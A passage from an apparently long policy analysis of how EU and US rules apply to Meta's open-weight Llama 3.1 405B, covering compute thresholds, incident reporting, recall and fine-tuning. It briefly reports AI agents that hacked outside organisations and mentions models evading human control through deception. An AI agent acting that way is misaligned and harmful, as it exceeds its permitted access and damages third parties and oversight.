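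Many of the Code's suggested safety measures lose their effect once users can download a model. A provider can filter a model's inputs and outputs only on its own servers, and users can reverse training that makes a model refuse requests. Removing dangerous material from the training data is more durable, although someone with the right data could put the knowledge back. The Code also suggests staging access, for example by "not making the model parameters publicly available for download initially". A company could then watch how people use a hosted version before deciding whether to release the parameters, which it could not undo.

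Open release makes one commitment easier to meet. Signatories must normally give independent evaluators free access to their most capable model versions after release, and publishing the weights is one way to do this. Evaluators should also get the version with the fewest safety measures, which a company may not want to publish.

A provider can treat a model as a "safe reference model" if it was on the market before the chapter came out in July 2025, the provider knows enough about it, and there is no other good reason to think its risks unacceptable. Llama 3.1 405B meets the date condition. If it also meets the other two, Meta could skip several steps, including outside evaluation, for a new model that scored no higher than Llama on the relevant tests and had no features that made it more dangerous. Other companies could use Llama in the same way only if they had all the information needed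 for a full risk assessment. The public weights provide some of that information.

The comparison would be harder to use for Llama itself. Many closed models now score higher, but a provider must also check for differences in safeguards and in what users can do with the model. A closed model is a poor reference for an open one because letting people download the weights is a large difference of this kind.

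### Security

Samwald and colleagues ask signatories to protect a model's weights from theft by insiders and outside criminals, with measures such as encryption, access controls and background checks on staff. They envisage the outside attackers as roughly ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. The commitment ends when the provider publishes the weights or securely deletes them.

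For Llama 3.1 405B, this would have covered the period before 23 July 2024. Security matters before release even for a model the company intends to give away, because a thief could release it before testing was finished or after the company had decided against release. Meta would presumably still have to protect any versions it kept private, since the Commission treats a provider's later work on a model as part of that model's lifecycle.

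Releasing a model openly can also exempt competitors' weaker models from the Code's security commitment. The exemption covers any model whose capabilities are inferior to those of at least one model that anyone can download. The reasoning is that thieves would gain little by stealing something worse than what they can get for free. But the Code does not specify which capabilities to compare, and it would be a mistake to exempt a model that is weaker overall but better at something dangerous.

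### Incidents

The AI Office counts an incident as serious if a model directly or indirectly leads to harms such as a death, a major disruption of critical infrastructure or serious damage to property. It also counts serious cybersecurity breaches, including theft of the weights. The Code's deadlines for a first report depend on the harm:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
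- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach;
- ten days for a death;
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights.

These periods start when the provider becomes aware that its model was involved. A company that hosts its own model may be able to search its records after a call from the police. Meta has no such records for copies of Llama that run on other people's machines, so it may never learn of an incident, in which case no deadline starts.

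Samwald and colleagues suggest methods that do not require access to users' conversations. Providers can monitor software repositories, known malware, public forums and social media, read press and police reports, and give developers and users a way to report problems. Meta's use policy for Llama 3.1 already lists separate channels for reporting bugs, risky outputs and policy violations.

Even if Meta learned of an incident, it would often struggle to explain it. The Code calls for a root cause analysis, including the inputs that led to the harmful output and any safeguards that failed. When someone runs a downloaded copy, they may be the only person who has the inputs, and they may be the attacker. Providers only have to report to the best of their knowledge and can note what is missing, so Meta could comply with a report that contains very little.

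### Withdrawal and recall

The European Commission can request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It prefers to start with technical discussions, and the law-firm blog WSGR Data Advisor (2026) describes these requests as meant for serious cases. In EU product law, withdrawal stops further supply, while recall applies to products that customers already have.

Meta could withdraw Llama 3.1 405B by taking down its own download page and asking other sites to remove their copies. This would make the model harder to find, and most businesses would probably stop adopting it.

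Recalling the model would mostly fail, partly for legal reasons. Under its licence, Meta can terminate a user's rights only if the user breaks the terms or brings certain intellectual-property claims. Users must delete the model after termination, but Meta has no contractual right to demand this from someone who has followed the terms. Samwald and colleagues mention changing a model's licence as one way to restrict its supply, but Meta's agreement has no clause letting it impose new terms on people who already have the model.

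The practical problem is larger, because Meta does not know where all the copies are and the licence allows people to modify and redistribute them. Some people have already repackaged the model. For example, Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, hosts a version for llamafile, a program that makes models easier to run. A recall would have to reach the people who repackaged the model and everyone who downloaded it from them.

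Withdrawing the model might even reduce Meta's duties. The Code defines post-market monitoring as lasting until the "retirement of the model from being made available on the market". If that covers only the provider's own supply, Meta could take down its download page and stop monitoring while other people's copies remained in use. If it also covers supply by others, the duty could last as long as anyone in the EU still offers a copy.

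## When the EU duties apply to this model and how Meta has responded

Meta does not yet have to meet any of these duties for Llama 3.1 405B. They have applied to newly marketed general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, but Article 111(3) of the AI Act gives providers of models that were on the EU market before that date until 2 August 2027 to comply.

Releasing the model nine days before the Act entered into force made no legal difference, because Meta would have had the same deadline if it had released the model in March 2025, when the Act was already in force. A company that places a similar model on the EU market today must comply from the first day, and so must Meta if it offers its newer Muse models there.

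The delay matters more for an open-weight model than for a hosted one because safeguards added later do not reach existing copies. Llama 3.1 405B will be three years old by the deadline. Meta could still test the published weights for dangerous capabilities then, but it could no longer use the results to decide whether to release the model.

### The 2026 amendments

The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through Regulation 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026), the EU published the regulation on 24 July, nine days before the Commission gained its enforcement powers over model providers.

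The amendments did not change Meta's deadline of 2 August 2027. The final text from the Council of the EU (2026) postpones the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment or policing, to December 2027 and August 2028. It also rewrites the transition rule for those systems and adds one for systems that generate synthetic content. It does not change the paragraph on older general-purpose models or the provision that started the model duties in August 2025. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which marks every change in the Act's text, shows the 2027 date unchanged.

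### What the guidelines excuse

Under the European Commission's guidelines, providers of existing models do not have to retrain them or make them "unlearn" material if they cannot do this for past actions, if some of the information about the training data is unavailable, or if retrieving it would be a disproportionate burden. They must disclose and justify each such case in their copyright policy and their public summary of the training content. That summary is due by 2 August 2027 for existing models, as Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General Purpose AI Obligations* explains.

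This could save Meta a lot of money. If some of the 15.6 trillion training tokens came from rights holders who had opted out, the only sure way to remove their influence would be to retrain the model without those tokens. At the $2 per chip-hour that Jack Clark assumed in his estimate, repeating the original run would cost about $62 million in chip time alone. Retraining would also achieve little, because people could keep using the old weights.

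The excuses concern training data and copyright, and the guidelines contain nothing similar for the systemic-risk duties. Meta could not, for example, cite poor records from 2024 to justify skipping an evaluation of Llama 3.1 405B in 2027. The AI Office does promise to help providers of older models prepare for the deadline.

### When Meta has to notify the Commission

It is unclear when Meta must notify the Commission about Llama 3.1 405B. Notice is normally due within two weeks of a model crossing the compute threshold, but this model crossed it before the Act was in force. The main possibilities are mid-August 2025 (two weeks after the duties began) and 2 August 2027.

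One argument for the earlier date is that notification takes a provider very little effort, and the Commission needs it to know which models to supervise. The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, a web page that summarises the guidelines, says that from 2 August 2025 providers of the most advanced models are "legally obliged to notify the AI Office". Read alone, that sentence could include models already on the market.

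The case for 2027 is stronger. Article 111(3) covers "the obligations laid down in this Regulation" without exceptions, and these obligations include notification. The full European Commission guidelines set the mid-August 2025 date only for models that providers meant to place on the market after 2 August 2025. The Commission's *General FAQ* likewise ties notification to models "to be placed on the EU market". Even if a court preferred the earlier date, the Commission would be unlikely to fine Meta for missing it, because Article 101 allows fines only for intentional or negligent breaches and Meta could point to the Commission's own wording.

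If Meta wants to argue that Llama 3.1 405B is no longer among the most advanced models, it would do better to notify the Commission some months before the August 2027 deadline. The Commission has been able to rule on providers' arguments against the systemic-risk classification since August 2025, but the extra duties continue while it decides. If Meta waited until the deadline, it could owe the full set of duties until the Commission answered.

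There is no public record of Meta confirming that it has notified the Commission about this model. Meta may still have done so, because providers submit notifications through EU SEND, a confidential platform. The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models, which would help show whether Meta gave notice, but the Commission's guidance for providers does not include one.

### How a downloadable model reaches the market

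The 2027 deadline depends on when Meta placed the model on the EU market. The Act defines this as the first time someone supplies the model for distribution or use in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not they charge for it. The European Commission gives the example of a model first uploaded to a public repository for direct download in the EU. The provider is the company that developed and uploaded the model, not the website that hosts the files.

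Meta released Llama 3.1 405B on 23 July 2024. It clearly meant the release to include Europe, since the licence names an Irish subsidiary as the contracting party for users there.

Because only the first supply counts, someone downloading the model for the first time in 2026 does not change the date it was placed on the market. The guidelines' examples refer to a model made available "for the first time", and they treat a model as one thing throughout its development, supply and use. But the guidelines also tell readers to interpret the examples in line with the Blue Guide, the Commission's handbook on product rules, which treats each individual product as placed on the market separately. Under that approach, a toy made today must meet today's rules even if the factory has sold the same design for years. Applied to software downloads, it would bring each new copy of Llama under the current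 rules.

The transition also covers older models throughout their lifecycle, including the provider's later work on them. Meta could apparently fine-tune Llama 3.1 405B again, release the improved version in early 2027 and keep the August deadline. A company that started a new large pre-training run would not get the later deadline, even if its model were weaker.

### If Meta withdrew the model

The text of the Act gives little support for the idea that Meta could avoid the duties by taking down the official download before August 2027. Article 111(3) applies to models that "have been placed on the market" before August 2025, which would still be true of Llama 3.1 405B after Meta stopped supplying it, and the Act makes no exception for models withdrawn before the deadline. The guidelines do not discuss what happens when a provider withdraws an open-weight model and copies stay online.

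The European Commission's broad view of a model's lifecycle supports the same conclusion, because it covers use as well as availability. The duty to assess and reduce systemic risks lasts throughout the lifecycle, so if people in the EU were still using copies, the Commission could argue that the duty continued.

If Meta withdrew the model, no one else would clearly become its provider. A person who re-uploads the unmodified files did not develop the model, so they do not fit the Act's definition of a provider. If withdrawal ended Meta's duties, a widely used model could be left with no responsible provider, which is a good reason to doubt that a court would read the Act that way.

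Meta could reasonably reply that several duties, such as keeping documentation up to date for businesses that want to build on a model, make little sense for a company that no longer offers it. Fines must also be proportionate, and the Commission has to consider how serious a breach is and how long it lasts. The Commission would probably not spend much effort on an old model that its developer had withdrawn, unless someone had used a copy to cause serious harm.

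Meta would also have to remove the model from any products it offers in the EU, because a provider that builds its own model into a product is also supplying the model. The European Commission's question-and-answer page describes an exception for some purely internal uses, but the exception does not cover models with systemic risk.

### Meta's refusal to sign the Code of Practice

Meta announced on 18 July 2025, the day the Commission issued its guidelines, that it would not sign the Code of Practice. Joel Kaplan, the company's chief global affairs officer, wrote on LinkedIn that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". He said the Code created legal uncertainty for model developers and that some of its measures went far beyond the Act. He also warned that it would hold back the development and use of frontier models in Europe and hurt European companies that wanted to build on them.

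Kaplan did not specify which measures he meant. The Code's safety chapter is much more detailed than Article 55, but a company that thinks it goes too far can meet the same duties in another way. Most of Meta's largest competitors, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, signed the Code.

Kaplan also cited a letter in which more than 40 large European companies, including Airbus and Siemens, asked the EU to "stop the clock" on the Act. The 2026 amendments delayed the rules for high-risk systems, but not those for general-purpose models.

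Refusing to sign is not a breach of the Act, but it changes how the European Commission supervises a company. The Commission says it will focus on whether signatories follow the Code, and it may take their commitments into account when it sets a fine. Companies that do not sign must report their own measures to the AI Office. They may also get more requests for information and for access to their models for testing, because the AI Office will know less about what they are doing.

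Until August 2026, the AI Office also treated signatories that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith, according to the European Commission's FAQ. Meta gave up this leniency for its newer models but lost nothing for Llama 3.1 405B, since that model's deadline falls a year later.

### The EU clause in later Llama licences

Meta has also withheld some later models from European developers. In July 2024, a few days before it released Llama 3.1 405B, the company told the news site Axios that it would not release its upcoming multimodal (image and text) models in the EU. It blamed "the unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment".

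Two months later, Meta released Llama 3.2 with two models that could read images. Its terms do not license those two models to individuals who live in the EU or companies whose principal place of business is there. The text-only models in the same release have no such restriction. Meta included the same restriction in the Llama 4 terms in April 2025, and it covers the whole family because every Llama 4 model is multimodal.

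Axios reported in 2024 that Meta's main concern was data protection law, although people often cite this clause as a reaction to the AI Act. The Irish regulator had recently asked Meta to delay training on Europeans' Facebook and Instagram posts. The clause is therefore weak evidence that the 10^25 threshold led Meta to restrict its models in Europe. Llama 3.1 405B is evidence against that idea, because it was well above the threshold and Meta still offered it to Europeans without this restriction shortly before the Act entered into force.

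The clause may not keep the later models outside the Act. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a developer outside the EU can avoid becoming the provider of a model that reaches the EU inside another company's product only if it excludes distribution and use there "in a clear and unequivocal way", including use in products meant for the EU market. If it does, the company that brings the product to the EU becomes the provider. Meta's clause excludes developers based in the EU but expressly allows people there to use products that contain the models. An American company could therefore build an app on Llama 4 and sell it in France without breaking the licence, and Meta would then probably be the provider of Llama 4 in the EU.

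The restriction could also make Meta lose the longer deadline. If Llama 4 first reached Europe inside a product launched after 2 August 2025, the duties would have applied immediately. Llama 3.1 405B avoids this problem because Meta offered it openly in Europe from the start.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of a provider's worldwide annual turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. Meta's revenue in 2025 was roughly $200 billion, so its maximum fine would be about $6 billion. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and hear its response, according to Osborne Clarke's text. The Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

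The Commission cannot yet fine Meta for failing to meet the model duties for Llama 3.1 405B, because the deadline has not passed. It may already be able to request information about the model. Stan (2026) points out in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that refusing such a request is a separate ground for a fine.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such providers in the EU. Mätzler writes that the AI Office had been very cooperative until then, but now expected companies to have their documentation ready and either to have signed the Code or to be complying in another way. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55.

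Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, described the requests in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* (2026). The Commission asked how companies prevent people or AI systems from stealing their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model's use after release. It also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules. These companies had either not published the required summary of their training data or not answered earlier informal questions.

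It is not publicly known whether Meta received a request. Virkkunen confirmed that some developers of the "most advanced" models had received them but did not name the developers. Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral did not immediately reply when Euractiv asked whether the Commission had contacted them. Meta would be a natural recipient because it did not sign the Code, but Virkkunen said the Commission had not written to every provider, since it was already in close contact with some.

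The Commission's most visible cases since then have involved other companies. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. In November the Commission asked both companies for more details, including how many incidents had occurred and how they had changed their safety practices (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Llama 3.1 405B, an old open-weight model with a 2027 deadline, is unlikely to be a priority while the AI Office is handling these cases.

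Uuk also describes an open letter from three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, who want the Commission to use its full powers, including fines and removal from the market. They argue that the strictest duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and that the EU should be able to check those declarations, including compute figures. An error in Meta's token count would have to be very large to bring Llama 3.1 405B below 10^25, but a much smaller error could let a model closer to the threshold avoid the extra duties.

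Under draft procedural rules described in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026), the AI Office would have five years to impose a fine. Each of six investigative steps would restart that period, up to a maximum of ten years. If the limit applied to a breach over Llama 3.1 405B and ran from August 2027, the AI Office could fine Meta until at least August 2032, eight years after the model's release.

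## The American reporting line of 10^26 and what came after it

No American compute threshold has ever applied to Llama 3.1 405B. Its training compute was below the 10^26 threshold in President Biden's executive order, above which companies only had to send reports. California, New York and Illinois have since put the same threshold into state laws, which may apply to Meta because of its newer models.

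### What companies had to report

Section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110 told the Secretary of Commerce to collect reports from companies that were developing, or showed an intent to develop, "potential dual-use foundation models". Under the definition in the Federal Register text, such a model:

- learns from broad data;
- generally uses self-supervision, which means learning from raw data (for example, by predicting the next word) without labels that people have added;
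- has at least tens of billions of parameters;
- works across a wide range of contexts;
- performs well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or would do so after easy modification.

The order's examples of such tasks are helping with biological and similar weapons, carrying out powerful automated cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model could meet the definition even if its developer had added safeguards against these uses. This rule makes sense for open-weight models because users can remove their safeguards.

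Llama 3.1 405B clearly has the first four features. The last is debatable, but Meta did not have to settle this because the interim reporting duty depended only on compute. A developer did not have to report a model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, even if it fit the whole definition, but did have to report one above that threshold, even if nobody had shown that it was dangerous.

The order set a threshold a thousand times lower, at 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. It does not explain the difference, but its drafters presumably thought that a specialised biological model could be dangerous at a much smaller size than a general one.

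Companies above either threshold had to report on three subjects:

- their current and planned training, including how they protected it from attackers;
- who owned and possessed the model's weights, and how they kept the weights secure;
- the results of red-team tests, and what they had done to make the model safer.

Under the order, companies were expected to test their models according to guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US standards agency. Until that guidance existed, they had to report the results of any tests they had run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of software to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. Section 4.2 did not oblige them to run these tests, so a company that had run none would have had little to report.

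The section also contained no licence requirement, waiting period or minimum safety standard, and gave officials no power to stop a release. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that, among other things, lets the president demand information from industry.

### If Meta had trained the model for longer

Llama 3.1 405B would have crossed the American threshold after about 41 trillion training tokens, instead of the 15.6 trillion Meta used. With 16,384 chips at the same pace, that run would have taken almost seven months instead of two and a half.

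The order covered planned training as well as finished models, so Meta would have had to file its first report well before release. On 26 January 2024, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent a mandatory survey to companies it thought were developing or planning models above the reporting threshold. The Federal Register's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) describes the survey but does not name the companies. If Meta had been planning a run above 10^26, it would probably have had to answer the survey about six months before it released the weights.

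Before 23 July 2024, Meta could have told BIS which staff had access to the weights and how it protected them. After that date, anyone could get a copy, so those answers would have been out of date. The test results would have stayed useful for longer, though Meta's paper on the model already describes tests of whether it helped people with cyberattacks or with chemical and biological weapons. The public would have learned nothing from the reports, because BIS treats such information as confidential.

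Meta could then have released the model the same day. Officials concerned by the report could have asked the company to wait or looked for authority in another law, but the reporting requirement gave them no power to delay the release.

### The separate line for computing clusters

The order also required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster to report its existence, location and total computing power, whatever they used it for. The interim definition covered machines in a single data centre, connected by a network faster than 100 gigabits per second, with a theoretical maximum capacity of 10^20 operations per second for training AI.

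Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on up to 16,384 H100 chips in a cluster of 24,576, one of two it had built at that size. Its paper places the cluster in a single data-centre building and gives the network speed as 400 gigabits per second. Whether Meta had to report the cluster therefore depends on its theoretical computing speed.

That speed varies with the number format, which the order does not specify. Nvidia also advertises a doubled speed for "sparse" calculations, where the chip skips half of a model's parameters because they are zero. Clark explains that the H100's advertised speed of 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second includes this doubling, which generally does not help with training.

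| Number format | Peak speed of one H100 (trillion FLOP per second) | Peak speed of 24,576 H100s (FLOP per second) | H100s needed to reach 10^20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 989 | 2.4 × 10^19 | 101,100 |
| 16-bit, sparse | 1,979 | 4.9 × 10^19 | 50,500 |
| 8-bit | 1,979 | 4.9 × 10^19 | 50,500 |
| 8-bit, sparse | 3,958 | 9.7 × 10^19 | 25,300 |

Meta's cluster is below the threshold in every row, but only 3 per cent below in the last, where another 87 eight-chip servers would have taken it over. The ordinary 8-bit figure seems the best reading of the order, since "theoretical maximum" suggests the fastest format and "for training AI" suggests leaving out sparsity. On that reading, the cluster had about half the reportable speed. Even if Meta had linked both of its clusters in one data centre, the total would have been 9.7 × 10^19, still slightly below the threshold.

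A company with a larger cluster than Meta's could have had to report the cluster but not the model trained on it. If it had repeated Meta's training run on 51,000 H100s, the cluster's theoretical 8-bit speed would have been just above 10^20 operations per second, enough to require a report on the cluster. At the 400 trillion operations per second that Meta achieved on each chip, the run would have taken about three weeks, not counting interruptions. It would have used 3.8 × 10^25 operations, too few to require a report on the model. Reaching 10^26 would have taken about eight weeks on the same cluster.

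Conversely, Meta's 24,576 chips, working at the same rate, would pass 10^26 operations in about four months without the cluster itself being reportable.

Meta probably crossed the hardware threshold while the order was still in force. In October 2024, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told investors that the company was training Llama 4 on a cluster of more than 100,000 H100s. In theory, that many chips can perform about 2 × 10^20 8-bit operations per second. If they were in one data centre, Meta had to report the cluster regardless of how much compute Llama 4 took.

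The order combined the two thresholds in a provision about foreign customers of American cloud companies. It directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring those companies to report any foreign customer who trained a model that could help with malicious cyber activity. In the meantime, a model met that description if it needed more than 10^26 operations and the customer trained it on a cluster capable of at least 10^20 operations per second. The provision did not apply to Meta, an American company using its own machines.

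### The proposed rule of September 2024

Seven weeks after Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, BIS proposed to replace its one-off survey with regular reporting. Companies would notify BIS every quarter if they were conducting, or planned to conduct within six months, a training run above 10^26 operations, or if they had or planned to get a large enough cluster. A company that meant to start such a run in April would have had to notify BIS by 15 January. BIS would then send detailed questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer them.

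The proposal kept both numbers but made them easier to apply. It counted a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations, as Meta did for its figure of 3.8 × 10^25. If BIS had counted the pair as one, Llama 3.1 405B's total would have been 1.9 × 10^25, and the threshold would in effect have been twice as high.

For clusters, BIS specified that speed be measured "without sparsity", which rules out the figure that brought Meta's cluster within 3 per cent of the threshold. BIS also raised the minimum network speed to 300 gigabits per second and no longer required the machines to be in a single data centre. Two distant clusters with a fast enough link could then have counted as one. BIS still did not specify a number format, so a cluster of 60,000 H100s would have been above the threshold in 8-bit arithmetic and below it in 16-bit.

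The proposal was less clear about which operations to add up for a model. It defined a training run as any process by which a model learns from data, including fine-tuning. A developer who used 9 × 10^25 operations for pre-training and 2 × 10^25 for fine-tuning could have argued that these were two runs, each below the threshold. Generating synthetic data would apparently not have counted, since the model does not learn while generating it. The EU counts compute cumulatively, which leaves much less room for such arguments.

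BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the rule's thresholds for models and clusters, and that the threshold for models was higher than "all or virtually all models in use". It estimated the total work for new respondents at 5,000 hours a year, or about 330 hours each if there were 15, which is very little for companies that spend tens of millions of dollars on one training run.

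BIS wanted the information mostly for defence reasons. Makers of military equipment and security software were starting to build on these models, so the government wanted to know which ones existed and how reliable they were. BIS also wanted to prepare for foreign adversaries or terrorists using the models. This second reason applies most to open-weight models, because an adversary can download them. However, the threshold was too high to cover the largest open-weight model then available.

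The comment period ended on 11 October 2024, and BIS had not finalized the rule when President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. Meta and other developers then no longer had a federal duty to report on a model because of its training compute.

### The AI Diffusion rule

A week before the revocation, BIS had issued another rule that used 10^26, the "Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion", to restrict where models could be exported. Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access to Frontier AI* (2025) explains how the rule worked. The rule relied on export-control law instead of Biden's order, so it did not end when the order was revoked.

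The rule would have required a licence to export the weights of certain closed models, meaning models whose developers had not published the weights, if they were trained with at least 10^26 operations. BIS also claimed authority over such models if a company trained them outside the United States with advanced chips subject to American export controls. Companies from the US and 18 allied countries and territories could have used an exception for many destinations if they stored the weights securely. For most other exports of controlled weights, BIS would have presumed that it should deny the licence.

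The licence requirement was much stronger than Biden's reporting requirement, because BIS could refuse a licence. But it did not apply to published weights, whatever their training compute. Even a larger version of Llama 3.1 405B, trained with more than 10^26 operations, would not have needed an export licence once Meta had published it. Before publication, Meta might have needed a licence to copy it to a data centre abroad.

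According to *The Open Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, BIS justified the exemption by saying that the economic and social benefits of open weights "currently outweigh the risks". NTIA, another agency in the Commerce Department, had already found too little evidence to justify restrictions. The essay also gives a constitutional reason. American courts have treated computer code as protected speech, so requiring a licence to publish weights could amount to censorship in advance. Courts are less certain to treat weights the same way, because weights are billions of numbers that no person wrote. BIS avoided that dispute by exempting published models.

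A strong open-weight release could also have exempted other companies' closed models, because the rule did not cover any closed model less powerful than the most powerful open-weight one. Presumably BIS saw little point in guarding something worse than what anyone can download. If BIS had measured power by training compute, which it called a reasonable proxy for performance, Llama 3.1 405B would not have exempted any closed models, because all those the rule controlled had taken at least 2.6 times as much compute. An open-weight model at 2 × 10^26 operations would have exempted every closed model between 10^26 and that figure.

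None of this took effect. On 13 May 2025, two days before the licence requirements were due to start, BIS announced that it was rescinding the rule. It told its officers not to enforce the rule and promised a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*.

The formal repeal took much longer. In February 2026 BIS sent a final rule to the White House budget office for review, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Sends AI Action Plan Final Rule to OMB* (2026). BIS had earlier said it planned to rescind "portions" of the Diffusion rule's changes and issue a more streamlined framework, which suggests it meant to keep some of those changes.

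### Federal policy since June 2026

The federal government is again reviewing advanced models, but no longer selects them by compute. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, told agencies to develop classified tests to identify "covered frontier models" by their cyber capabilities. The Congressional Research Service describes the scheme as voluntary. Developers may give the government up to 30 days to examine a new model before they share it with other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

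The White House finalised the testing framework in August 2026 but had not released it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). In *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Licensing System*, Conner (2026) writes that the framework was still secret in mid-October and that it was unclear which models it covered. Unlike a compute threshold, a secret test does not let developers know before training whether a model will be covered.

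The voluntary scheme for reviewing models before release has little bearing on Llama 3.1 405B, which people have been downloading since 2024. The administration has also gone beyond voluntary reviews. According to the Congressional Research Service, it required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. Meta could not comply with a similar demand for Llama 3.1 405B because, unlike Anthropic, it does not control access to the copies people have downloaded.

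### The state laws

The 10^26 threshold now matters mainly in three states. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026 and is milder than SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. The trade publication The Paypers summarises the California and New York laws in *New York RAISE Act* (2026), and the law firm Morrison Foerster covers the Illinois law in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

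| Law | In force from | Main duties for large developers |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 |

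Llama 3.1 405B is not a "frontier model" under these laws, because it took less than 10^26 operations to train. California's definition also counts the compute the developer uses for any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. But even the generous estimate of 4.8 × 10^25 operations for all of Meta's work on the model is less than half of the threshold, so Meta would have to use more compute on further training than it has used on the model so far to reach it.

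Whether the laws apply to Meta as a company depends on whether it has trained, or started to train, at least one model above 10^26. Under SB 53, that would make it a frontier developer. The law reserves its heaviest duties for frontier developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. New York uses the same revenue figure, and Meta's revenue is about 400 times that.

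Meta has probably trained a model using more than 10^26 operations. Its recent Muse Wonder model is an obvious candidate, though strong performance does not prove that its training passed that threshold. An unreleased model above the threshold would also count. Meta will soon have to take a position on whether it has crossed the threshold in New York, which has opened registration for large frontier developers.

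Even if Meta qualifies under SB 53 through a newer model, the law's main duties do not cover Llama 3.1 405B. Developers must report critical safety incidents that involve their frontier models, so Meta would not have to tell California about a disaster that someone caused with Llama 3.1 405B. From August 2027, however, it may have to report the same event to the EU's AI Office if the model is still in the systemic-risk tier.

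California's law would not have prevented the release of a larger Llama either. Its definition of deployment includes making a model available for others to modify or copy, which covers publishing the weights. A large developer that releases a frontier model this way must publish a report, including a summary of its risk assessments, by the day of release. Unlike the reports under Biden's order, this one is public, so outside researchers can compare it with their own tests of the weights.

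Congress may override these laws. EY (2026) describes a federal bill, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026, that would require audits, transparency reports and incident reports from frontier developers. It would also block state laws that specifically regulate how companies develop AI models, while still letting states regulate how people use them. In July 2026 the Congressional Research Service still described the bill as a discussion draft.

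## How compute rules treat modified and distilled versions of open models

Anyone who downloads Llama 3.1 405B can train it further, make it smaller or use its outputs to train another model. Regulators then have to decide who is responsible for the result. The EU mainly compares the compute used to modify the model with the compute used to train the original model. California's legislature passed a bill with a similar test in 2024, but the governor vetoed it.

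### The one-third test

According to a recital of the AI Act, fine-tuning a general-purpose model can produce a new model, but the Act does not specify when whoever fine-tuned it becomes a provider. Under the European Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model becomes a provider only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative criterion is that the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

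For Llama 3.1 405B, a third of 3.8 × 10^25 is about 1.3 × 10^25 operations. At 2.43 trillion operations per token, that is enough to train the full-size model on another 5.2 trillion tokens. At Meta's pace, this would take about 10 million chip-hours, or $21 million at $2 per chip-hour. The true threshold may be somewhat higher, because the Commission uses the wider cumulative count for models in the systemic-risk tier. The generous estimate of 4.8 × 10^25 for all of Meta's work would put the threshold at 1.6 × 10^25, but outsiders have only the published figure of 3.8 × 10^25.

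A modifier who cannot know or estimate the original compute uses a fixed number instead. For a model in the systemic-risk tier, this is a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, enough to train a model the size of the 405B on 1.4 trillion tokens. Oddly, this means a company that keeps its training compute secret can lower the threshold for everyone who modifies its model. The fallback does not apply to the 405B because Meta published its training compute.

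A modifier who exceeded the threshold would currently have more to do than Meta. The Commission presumes that the new version of a systemic-risk model also has high-impact capabilities, so the modifier must notify the Commission and carry out the Article 55 duties. The modifier's technical documentation, copyright policy and training summary need to cover only the modification. But because the new model would reach the market after August 2025, the modifier would apparently get no grace period, while Meta has until August 2027 for the original.

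Meta could do the same training itself without creating a new model, because the one-third test applies only to other developers. In an earlier consultation draft, the AI Office (2025) proposed a compute test for original developers too.

### How much compute fine-tunes use

Two well-known fine-tunes of Llama 3.1 405B fall far below the compute threshold. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit, released Tülu 3 405B in January 2025. The company Nous Research released Hermes 4 405B in August 2025, after training it on about 60 billion tokens.

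| Modification or line | Basis | Operations | Share of the one-third line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 405B, main fine-tuning stage | 940,000 examples, used twice, all at 4,096 tokens | At most 1.9 × 10^22 | 0.15% |
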